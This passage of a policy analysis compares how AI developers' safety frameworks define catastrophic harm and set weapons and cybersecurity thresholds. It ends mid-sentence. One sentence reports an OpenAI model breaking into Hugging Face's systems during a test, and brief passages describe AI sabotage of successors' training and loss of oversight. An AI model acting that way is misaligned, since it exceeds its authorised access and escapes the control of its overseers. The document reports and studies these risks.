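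OpenAI explains in a footnote that it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. An attack that killed 30 people would fall outside the definition, but that doesn't mean OpenAI considers it acceptable. The footnote gives a reason for a high number, but not for choosing thousands rather than hundreds.

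OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was vaguer about how many people would have to be harmed. It used the term "catastrophic risk" for any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals", including existential risk. The 2025 version kept the sum of money but changed "many individuals" to "thousands", which ruled out readings as low as fifty people.

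### How OpenAI uses the definition

OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to choose which capabilities to track closely. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Net new" means that nobody could have caused the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021. The three areas that currently qualify are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

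OpenAI applies the severity criterion to each area as a whole, so an area meets it if there is one plausible way it could lead to severe harm. Biology qualifies because someone might start a pandemic. OpenAI then sets capability thresholds for the whole area, and it doesn't have to show that every attack covered by those thresholds would kill or gravely injure thousands of people.

Unlike California's definition, OpenAI's doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. But the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion has a similar effect. An area qualifies only if people would feel the severe harm immediately or could not realistically remedy it, which tends to exclude damage that builds up slowly and that people could still repair.

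In 2023 OpenAI also tracked persuasion, where the highest risk level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. It dropped the category in 2025 because persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm, and said it would handle them through other policies. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He had also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research. A model that could manipulate whole electorates might do enormous damage, but that damage would be hard to measure in deaths, injuries or dollars.

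### What High and Critical measure

High and Critical are thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI generally describes a High model as one that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing means, and a Critical model as one that creates a new means of causing severe harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

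The levels for biological and chemical weapons changed considerably between the two versions. The 2023 levels also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI has since moved to a list of subjects for further research.

| Level | What a model can do, 2023 version | What a model can do, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Help existing experts make a known weapon | No such level |
| High | Help anyone with basic training in a relevant field make a weapon, or enable an expert to develop a new kind | Help people with a basic technical background make known biological or chemical weapons |
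| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind, help anyone make a known weapon, or complete the production process without human help | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind, or complete the production of a regulated or new biological agent without human help |

In 2023, a model was Critical if it could enable anyone to make a known weapon or help an expert design a new pandemic germ. The 2025 version drops the first condition, so helping people make known weapons now leads to a High rating unless the model can do all the work itself. This makes Critical a somewhat better guide to how bad an attack could be. However, a model that helped an expert create a new but weak agent now meets neither definition, since High covers known agents and Critical requires a new agent to be highly dangerous. In 2023 that model was High, because OpenAI regarded weak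 new threats as an early sign of catastrophic ones.

To count as High, a model must also give novices meaningful help, or "uplift", compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A fixed baseline keeps the standard the same as chatbots improve. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small improvements could eventually enable novices to build a weapon without any single model adding much.

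OpenAI's High level is mainly about how likely attacks are, and its Critical level is mainly about how severe they could be. At High, the risk is that terrorists and other non-state attackers will use known agents more often. At Critical, the risk is that more people will be able to create a new agent that could cause "millions of deaths", with few defences available. The reference to millions of deaths dates from the 2023 version, which used almost the same words to justify the Critical level.

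### Would every attack covered by High harm thousands of people?

The description of High gives no death toll and doesn't require an attack to reach the thousands of victims in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Most past attacks with known agents killed far fewer people. The Tokyo sarin attack, the anthrax letters and the Oregon salmonella poisonings together killed fewer than 20. A model that enabled novices to repeat any of them could be High.

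Some known agents, such as smallpox, could do far more damage because they spread from person to person. If a model enabled a novice to make and release smallpox, the result could be a pandemic. "Known" means that an agent already exists, regardless of how many people it can kill. The High level therefore covers both attacks with limited casualties and potential pandemics, which call for different defences.

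OpenAI could defend the connection between High and severe harm by arguing that many small attacks might add up to thousands of casualties, since its definition of severe harm doesn't require them to come from a single incident. But that would take a great many attacks. Suppose novices now carry out one attack every ten years, each attack kills 20 people, and an AI model increases the rate to one attack a year. Expected deaths would rise from two a year to 20, which is terrible, but it would still take a century to reach 2,000.

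A better defence is that even if most attacks with known agents would kill few people, a small share might kill thousands. A model that made all such attacks more frequent would then increase the risk of severe harm. This fits OpenAI's description of High as an increase in existing risks. However, the size of the increase depends on what share of attacks would be that deadly, and the High threshold includes no estimate of that share.

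OpenAI notes in another footnote that biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones. It therefore concentrates on biological tests and uses the results as an indicator for the whole biological and chemical category. A model can thus receive a rating that covers chemical weapons based on its results in biological tests.

A High rating may also reflect caution more than evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That is a sensible policy for safeguards, since adding them too early does less harm than adding them too late. But a headline such as "OpenAI's new model can help novices make biological weapons" may state as fact something that OpenAI was only unable to rule out.

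### Does Critical always mean millions of deaths?

OpenAI's figure of millions applies to one part of the Critical level, the development of a highly dangerous new agent. The company's example is an agent comparable to those in "CDC Class A", which it describes as combining high mortality with ease of transmission. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, calls this group Category A. It includes smallpox and plague, but also anthrax and botulism, which don't ordinarily spread between people. An agent could therefore be as dangerous as some members of the group without being able to cause a pandemic. OpenAI's reference to transmission and its promise to contribute to pandemic preparedness if a model reaches this level suggest that it means the contagious ones.

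A model can also become Critical by completing the production of a regulated agent without human help, even if the agent is a known one that doesn't spread, such as anthrax. The 2023 version justified including automation separately, saying it could make attacks possible on an "unprecedented and massive scale". The 2025 version states only the risk from new agents. Its reasoning about millions of deaths from a new contagious disease does not apply to automation, though automation may still belong at this level because a model that can make one batch can make many.

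### Why OpenAI has a second document with a figure of 50

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework's risks of "severe harm" include the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in property damage or losses. Another OpenAI document uses the same term for harm to thousands of people.

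The second document also leaves serious injuries out of its figure, while the California statute counts them. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would meet the statute's figure but not OpenAI's. This is probably loose paraphrase rather than an attempt to promise less. OpenAI uses the word "includes" before the figure, which leaves room for other harms, and says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as the California law defines them. But a reader who relied on OpenAI's summary would still get the threshold wrong.

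OpenAI says its two documents do different jobs. When announcing the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of that approach to particular legal duties. The Frontier Governance Framework also says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because the latter reflects the company's own developing practice.

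Having two documents is not suspicious in itself, since different laws require different paperwork. The legal document also covers some risks that the Preparedness Framework leaves out. One is harmful manipulation, which signatories of the EU code must examine. OpenAI removed the related category of persuasion from the Framework.

The biological capability thresholds, however, barely change between the two documents. Tier 2 in the Frontier Governance Framework covers a model that helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, in nearly the same words as High, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. If OpenAI had based its thresholds on how many people a model could endanger, one would expect the threshold for endangering 51 people to be lower than the one for endangering thousands.

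There is a reasonable case for using one capability threshold for harms of different sizes. A model that can guide a novice through making a known agent might contribute to 60 deaths or to 6,000, depending on the agent, the attacker and luck. No test can distinguish a model that could contribute to at most 60 deaths from one that could contribute to more, and the same safeguards may work against both. But when the threshold is shared, nobody can infer the size of the harm from a High or Tier 2 rating.

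OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Where practicable, it makes these estimates using the tiers, which describe what a model could do or help someone do. The tiers rank models from less to more dangerous but don't specify a number of deaths or the probability of an attack.

### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI first gave a model a Critical rating in September 2026, for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Neither condition refers to how many people an attack would hurt.

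On August 7, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra. By September 1 it had decided that the model met the threshold. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it gave these reasons:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks.
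- OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that it had discovered during the test.
- In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

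This is strong evidence of what Astra can do to software, but it includes no estimate of deaths. The same attack on an operating system could expose personal photos or shut down a hospital's intensive care unit, and OpenAI did not have to predict which before applying the rating.

The framework's description of the risk gives no figure either. OpenAI warns that such a model could lead to "catastrophe from unilateral actors", for example if they hacked military or industrial systems. OpenAI therefore links Critical to millions of deaths in biology but gives no number in cybersecurity. In AI self-improvement, Critical depends only on research ability. A model can reach it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

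OpenAI had also made the cybersecurity condition easier to meet. The 2023 version required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 version requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The published evidence, which covers a browser and an operating system, falls far short of showing that Astra can break all software. Astra could still have qualified under the 2023 version's condition on new kinds of attack, which hardly changed.

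In response to the rating, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Some of these measures also followed an incident in which another OpenAI model, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether a partial pause satisfied the framework's instruction to halt development depends on when OpenAI had "specified" safeguards for a Critical model, a step the 2025 document had left for later.

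OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after announcing the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. The Critical rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, but the decision to release it depended on how well the safeguards limit that ability. The safeguards include training Astra to refuse harmful requests, monitoring it for unauthorised actions and restricting its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes further protections for use inside the company, such as encrypting copies of the model and alerting staff who can stop its work.

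OpenAI justified the release by concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The framework defines severe harm as harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so this conclusion does not address how likely Astra is to contribute to an attack that kills 60 people. OpenAI also does not quantify "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter ailabwatch, had already judged the 2025 version better than the old one but underspecified, partly because it did not state how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

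The replacement may fill some of these gaps. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework now that its models are approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new version will bring together the company's monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release, but does not mention changing the definition of severe harm.

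## What does Anthropic mean by "catastrophic"?

OpenAI uses one figure for severe harm in its safety framework and a much lower one in the document it wrote for regulators. Anthropic's definitions vary more between documents. In its main safety policy, the company first used a figure of thousands of deaths, later dropped it, and now gives existential threats as an example of catastrophic risk. Its proposals to legislators follow California's SB 53, under which a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries counts as catastrophic.

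The main policy is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary document that Anthropic first published in September 2023 and has revised eight times. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, seems to be current.

### Thousands of deaths in 2023

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risks as risks of large-scale devastation, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. OpenAI used the same dollar figure three months later and adopted a similar figure for people in 2025, though it counts grave injuries as well as deaths. An attack that killed 500 people and gravely injured 3,000 would meet OpenAI's definition, but it might or might not meet Anthropic's, because Anthropic gave its figures only as an example. Anthropic added in a footnote that some catastrophes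 could be "significantly worse than even this", so thousands of deaths were roughly the minimum for a catastrophe.

As worded, Anthropic's test of contribution was stricter than California's, which asks only whether a developer's work contributed materially. If a terrorist releases a germ that a chatbot helped him make, the chatbot has directly caused the deaths only in a loose sense. Yet Anthropic listed this kind of misuse first among its sources of catastrophic risk, so it can't have meant to exclude it. According to the footnote, the company wanted to exclude broad social changes in which AI plays an indirect part.

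Anthropic built its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on this definition, loosely modelling them on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, posed no risk of catastrophe. ASL-2 models, including Anthropic's own Claude 2, showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks allowed, or if it showed early signs that it could replicate itself without human help.

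Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its safeguards fell short of the level a model required. An increased risk of thousands of deaths could, in principle, trigger such a pause or delay. But Anthropic was still developing its tests for weapons, and it acknowledged that people disagreed about how attacks with them would happen.

### Weapons thresholds with no number

Anthropic had removed the figure by May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, a phrase that also appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). But it doesn't specify how much harm that is, and its glossary has no entry for "catastrophic". Anthropic probably removed the figure in its October 2024 rewrite, since the two updates after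 that were small. The changelog describes eleven changes made in that rewrite, but doesn't mention the removal.

The 2025 policy relied on capability thresholds instead, two of which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crossed the first, CBRN-3, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, and compared what they could do with full access to the model and with only the online resources available in 2023. The second, CBRN-4, concerned help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A model crossed this threshold if it could help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class state programme.

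CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 differ in who the model helps and how much it helps them. Neither threshold depends on how many people the weapon could kill. Read literally, CBRN-3 covers help with a crude chemical weapon that could kill five people. Anthropic justified the safeguards for CBRN-3 by saying that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause "this sort of damage", but it had not specified what sort of damage it meant.

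Anthropic may have made that judgment in private. In a footnote, it admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and that it kept a confidential list of the CBRN capabilities that would lead it to add stronger protections. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The secrecy is reasonable, because a ranking of the most worrying capabilities would help an attacker, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had dozens of deaths in mind or thousands.

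Like OpenAI, Anthropic could treat a model as having crossed a threshold because it was unsure whether the model had. It would do so if it could not show that a model was safely below CBRN-3, and it warned that this might go on for a long time with models that weren't demonstrably close to the threshold.

### A "plain meaning" that isn't plain

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, gave "catastrophic risk" a legal definition. Eight weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a new definition of its own in a footnote, and the company has not changed the wording since. The term now refers "generally" to the gravest harm that advanced AI might do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says that it uses the term in its "plain meaning" and does not adopt any statutory definition, and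 that it deals with the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 elsewhere.

Lawyers use "plain meaning" for the ordinary sense of a word that a statute leaves undefined. The plain meaning of "catastrophe" includes a burst dam or a plane crash that kills 200, and few people would reserve the word for threats to the survival of humanity. Anthropic's examples therefore describe much worse harm than the plain meaning requires. The words "generally" and "such as" leave it unclear whether the examples are typical cases or the most extreme ones.

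Anthropic's definition now points to worse outcomes than in 2023, and its promise to pause has more conditions. In 2023 it promised to pause if its own safeguards were inadequate. In version 3.0 it separated what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations alone. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the world might end up less safe. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and says it may pause in other cases.

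### The two weapons thresholds in version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. One covers AI systems whose sabotage could permanently and substantially raise the odds of "a later global catastrophe". A system could meet that description without having hurt anyone, for instance if it could secretly alter the training of its successors. Another covers the automation of research and, for now, depends on the pace of AI progress. The question of how much harm counts as catastrophic arises mainly with the other two, which cover chemical and biological weapons.

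Like CBRN-3, the threshold for non-novel weapons concerns a novice with a science degree, but it adds that the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". This presumably excludes the crude device that could kill five people, but Anthropic gives no number, and its other statements support several answers. If "catastrophic" has the meaning in the general footnote, the weapon must be able to threaten humanity or destabilise global systems. Hardly any chemical weapon could do that, because it harms only the people exposed to it, so the word "chemical" in the threshold would be almost redundant. If "catastrophic" still has its 2023 meaning, thousands of deaths would be enough.

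It is also unclear what counts as "serious potential". An attacker with a large quantity of sarin might kill thousands of people under ideal conditions. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 or 14 people. Sarin is above the threshold if judged by its worst plausible use, but may not be if judged by what attackers have managed so far.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers those with "potential for catastrophic harm", and a footnote specifies that this means events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". By the lower count, COVID-19 killed about 7 million people. Because Anthropic refers to consequences, economic and social damage presumably also counts. The threshold nominally includes chemical weapons, but in practice it concerns harm on the scale of a pandemic.

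The wording of Anthropic's recommendations suggests that the COVID-19 footnote applies only to the threshold for novel weapons, even though both thresholds use the word "catastrophic". For non-novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause "catastrophic harm". For novel weapons, it recommends that they rule out "the sort of catastrophic harm discussed in the lefthand column", which is the column with the footnote. Anthropic wouldn't need to specify the sort if there were only one. The non-novel threshold therefore most likely includes smaller catastrophes, possibly down to thousands of deaths, but nothing in the policy confirms this.

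The two thresholds also leave a gap. Suppose a model enabled a well-funded team to design a new toxin that could kill 50,000 people. That is far fewer than COVID-19 killed, so the novel threshold doesn't cover the toxin. The other threshold doesn't either, because its heading limits it to non-novel weapons. OpenAI's levels have a similar gap for new agents that are not highly dangerous. Both companies assumed that new weapons worth a separate threshold would be extremely deadly.

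### From "far beyond" COVID-19 to "comparable"

The comparison with COVID-19 was originally more demanding. In version 3.0, the novel threshold covered weapons with potential for damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Anthropic changed this when it rewrote the whole threshold in version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026.

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
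|---|---|---|
| Harm the weapon could do | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| Who gets the help | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them create or obtain the weapon and use it | Replaces a world-leading specialist, so that the team can do everything from design to release |

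The two main changes lowered the severity threshold and raised the capability threshold. A weapon that could kill 10 million people is comparable to COVID-19 but not far beyond it, so only the later version covers it. A model that halved the time an expert team needed would have given significant help under the earlier wording. Under the new wording, the team must be able to complete the whole process with a model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have had to recruit. Anthropic suggests that only hundreds of such specialists exist. It compares what the team can do with what it could do if the best available AI models dated from 2023.

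The capability change probably affects how many models cross the threshold more than the change in death toll does, because a company can test what a model can do, but nobody can test whether a weapon that doesn't yet exist would kill 10 million people or 100 million. If so, the revision made the threshold harder to reach overall, even though it now covers weapons that would kill fewer people.

Anthropic has said very little about why it revised the threshold. In its update notes, Anthropic (2026) gives the purpose as "to better track the threat model of concern". The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the policy changes. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of changes to companies' terms, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 presents the revision as a clarification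 and not a change of substance. That may be true of the new wording about expertise, if Anthropic always meant irreplaceable specialists, but it isn't true of the new wording about harm. Perhaps the company noticed that a weapon exactly as destructive as COVID-19 would not have counted under "far beyond", but it has not said so.

### Anthropic's legal and lobbying documents

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company policies like the RSP as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California's legislators adopted the idea of a published safety framework but set their threshold far below the thousands of deaths in the first version of the RSP. Anthropic then moved its own policy towards a higher threshold.

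Anthropic deals with the difference through a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, all four kinds of CBRN weapon, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The company says this framework is for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the RSP remains a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law. Because SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, the compliance framework must address a foreseeable and material risk of 51 deaths or serious injuries.

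In June 2026 Anthropic published a third document, the Advanced AI Framework, with its recommendations to governments. Anthropic (2026) defines catastrophic risk in language close to SB 53's, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work will materially contribute to "significant death, injury, or damage". The main text gives no figure for "significant", and the only indication of size is a footnote recommending a definition in line with SB 53.

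The June proposal is stricter than California's law on incident reporting. Anthropic would have developers report any theft of a model's weights, not only thefts that lead to death or injury. Someone else may use a stolen model to cause harm months later, so waiting for an injury would defeat much of the purpose of reporting.

In June, Anthropic also suggested ways for governments to block dangerous models. In one option, an agency could act if a developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards in place. The harm did not have to be imminent, but imminence could justify temporary measures or a faster court case. The October draft bill does require an imminent risk. This is an important change, and a comparison of the casualty figures alone would miss it because the figure stayed the same. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants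 AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) correctly gives that figure as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### The range within one company

| Document | Size of harm | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 (2023) | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | Pause training or delay release until safeguards are ready |
| RSP 2.2 (2025), CBRN-3 | No number | Stronger safeguards |
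| RSP 3.4 (July 2026), general definition | Existential threats or destabilised global systems, as examples | Sets the scope of the policy |
| RSP 3.4, non-novel weapons | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Keep existing protections or improve them |
| RSP 3.4, novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | Protect against more kinds of misuse, advise policymakers |
| Frontier Compliance Framework | Set by SB 53: more than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Publish the framework and follow it |
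| Advanced AI Framework (June 2026) | "Significant death, injury, or damage", in line with SB 53 | Tests, publication, possibly a ban on release |
| Draft federal bill (October 2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Government may block the model |

Reported COVID-19 deaths are more than 100,000 times California's threshold, which also counts serious injuries. An existential threat would be about a thousand times worse than COVID-19. The documents also cover different dangers. The RSP has no threshold for cyberattacks, though all the other current documents include them, and the June proposal names biological weapons but not chemical ones.

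Suppose someone used a model's expert instructions to make a nerve agent and killed 200 people with it. This would be catastrophic harm under SB 53, and therefore under the compliance framework. It would be less severe than the RSP's 2023 example and far less severe than the existential threats in the RSP's current definition. Whether the model had crossed the non-novel threshold would depend on what the weapon could have done in a more successful attack. The June proposal adopts California's definition but leaves chemical weapons off its list of priorities, so developers might not have had to test for this danger.

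### Should one company use several definitions?

There are good reasons to keep the documents separate. A court can count 51 casualties, but it would struggle to decide whether global systems had been fundamentally destabilised. A law that applied only to existential threats would be almost impossible to enforce, mainly because nobody could prove the risk beforehand. A low threshold also suits a law that mostly requires paperwork.

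An internal policy serves a different purpose from a law. Anthropic says it wants the RSP to stay focused on its most central measures rather than expand to cover every legal obligation. If it had to give equal priority to every possible cause of 51 casualties, it would have less time to work on pandemic risks. A voluntary policy is also easier to correct. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons three months after publishing it, and few legislatures could act that quickly.

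Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models, and the February 2026 edition treated novel weapons as a separate threat. If a company representative tells a reporter that a model's catastrophic risk is low, the reporter can't know whether that covers an attack that kills 200 people or only a pandemic. In the RSP's general sense of "catastrophic", the statement could be true of a model that made the smaller attack much more likely.

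The ambiguity could also matter in court. California can fine a large developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk. If prosecutors relied on the statutory definition, Anthropic could reply that it was using the term as its own policy does, and that it had published the difference. It could make this defence only because it uses one term in two senses, and a judge might well reject it.

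Anthropic deserves credit for explaining in a footnote that the term has different meanings in the RSP and SB 53. But people who quote a sentence rarely include its footnote. Stating the size of the harm each time would be simpler, as Anthropic does for novel weapons by comparing the harm to COVID-19. It gives no such comparison for the non-novel threshold, for which it already has protections in place.

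## What do other AI developers use, and can the levels be compared?

In their safety policies, OpenAI and Anthropic tie some of their terms for harm to a number or a past event, while Google and Meta describe the harm with adjectives. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a December 2025 comparison by the research organisation METR, counted twelve developers with published policies, nine of which set capability thresholds.

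### Google's "severe" and "significant" harm

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) governs the Gemini models. Version 3.1 came out in April 2026, and *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that it was still the newest. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level if it may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" without safeguards. Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is "significant but not severe". The glossary explains both kinds of level but not the words "significant" and "severe". The framework gives no number of deaths or injuries, no sum of money and no probability.

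For CBRN weapons, a model reaches the critical level if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so Google takes probability into account but doesn't give a figure. The phrase could mean that the additional expected harm must reach the severe scale, or only that the model must make a severe event more likely. Suppose "severe" begins at 1,000 deaths, and a model adds a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that someone starts a pandemic that kills a million people. That is 100 extra expected deaths a year, so the model would reach the critical level only under the second reading.

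The results are reversed for a model that leads to a hundred extra attacks a year that each kill 20 people, which adds 2,000 expected deaths but no severe event. Google's wording for the tracked level refers to the harm that attacks "could result in", which suggests that the company is thinking about the size of a single attack.

The boundary between "significant" and "severe" affects which precautions apply to a model. At either level, Google must add safeguards and review the remaining risk before it releases the model outside the company. Only the critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risks are now acceptably low. Google also recommends a specific level of security to protect the weights of models at the critical level from insiders and well-resourced criminals, but recommends none for the tracked CBRN level. The protection for a model that could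 help someone kill 200 people therefore depends on whether Google considers 200 deaths severe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains a separate assessment for each CBRN level, so its staff presumably have some working idea of where the boundary lies.

In Google's framework, severe harm can't mean deaths alone, because the framework also has a critical level for harmful manipulation, which need not involve any deaths. Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially. OpenAI dropped harmful manipulation from its main framework.

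Google can still release a model that reaches the critical level if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and what other companies' models can do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Rivals' models don't affect the rating itself, because Google measures how much a model helps compared with a world without generative AI.

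### Who should decide what "severe" means?

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They added that deciding whether a given harm was severe was "the purview of society", not of Google DeepMind. The reviewers replied that society has reached no consensus, so a developer must make clear what scale of harm its safety claim covers. They also objected that the laboratory had not justified leaving less severe harm out of its argument.

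Google DeepMind is right that an AI company has no special authority to declare 900 deaths less than severe. But it could publish a working figure without claiming to settle the question for everyone. It already has to decide where severe harm begins, because its framework treats severe and significant harm differently. Society has begun to answer the question through the legislatures of California and New York, whose figure of 50 is low enough to include many events that do not "significantly harm humanity".

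The reviewers' own definition is also ambiguous. It gives "100–1000 deaths" as one way for an incident to be severe. The reviewers can't have meant 1,000 as an upper limit, because an incident that killed 1,500 people would then have to qualify by another route, such as losses above $1 billion. If they meant that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 1,000, it's unclear whether an incident that kills 300 is severe.

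### Meta's "catastrophic outcomes"

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, starts from a list of "catastrophic outcomes". For each outcome, Meta describes scenarios that could lead to it and tests whether a model would substantially contribute. Its criteria for the list closely resemble OpenAI's, but OpenAI sets a numerical threshold for the severity of harm, while Meta requires "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects.

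Some of the outcomes on the list seem much smaller than that. For cyberattacks, Meta's standard is "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", but it gives no figure for either. "Casualties" would normally include injured people, but Meta doesn't say so. One scenario is an attack that holds a single company to ransom or steals its most valuable intellectual property. Another outcome is large-scale fraud, with losses to "individuals or organizations". A scam that took $50 million from pensioners would be a significant loss by most standards, but not devastating to humanity.

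Meta's least severe weapons outcome is the spread of known "medium-impact" biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. Meta does not define medium impact. The catastrophe is that many more people have the weapons, even if no single attack is catastrophic. A model could therefore qualify by helping small groups carry out attacks that each kill a few dozen people. Meta lists high-impact weapons separately. Known high-impact weapons were all biological in the 2025 version, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, but Meta has since added chemical ones.

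For loss of control, the outcomes Meta lists are losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before release and losing the ability to monitor it in use. Neither is itself a harm to people, but Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

Meta is much more exact about tests. It gives models simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category stays at the lowest risk level, "moderate or lower". In one illustrative test on biological weapons, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. Meta does not convert these percentages into an estimate of casualties.

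Meta's two upper levels, High and Critical, cover the same scenarios, so they don't differ in the number of people at risk. A model is High if releasing it could substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. It is Critical if continuing to develop it could contribute that much, or if its release would be the controlling factor in a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. In 2025 the prescribed response to Critical was "Stop". Meta now allows development to continue with safeguards if the risk is "within acceptable levels". It also made High easier to reach. A model now has to be only a material factor in a scenario and no longer has to "uniquely enable" it. More models will therefore be rated High, but the rating no longer rules out release.

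### Microsoft, Amazon and others

Microsoft grades CBRN capabilities by who receives the help and what they could make. Its levels, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes them, run as follows:

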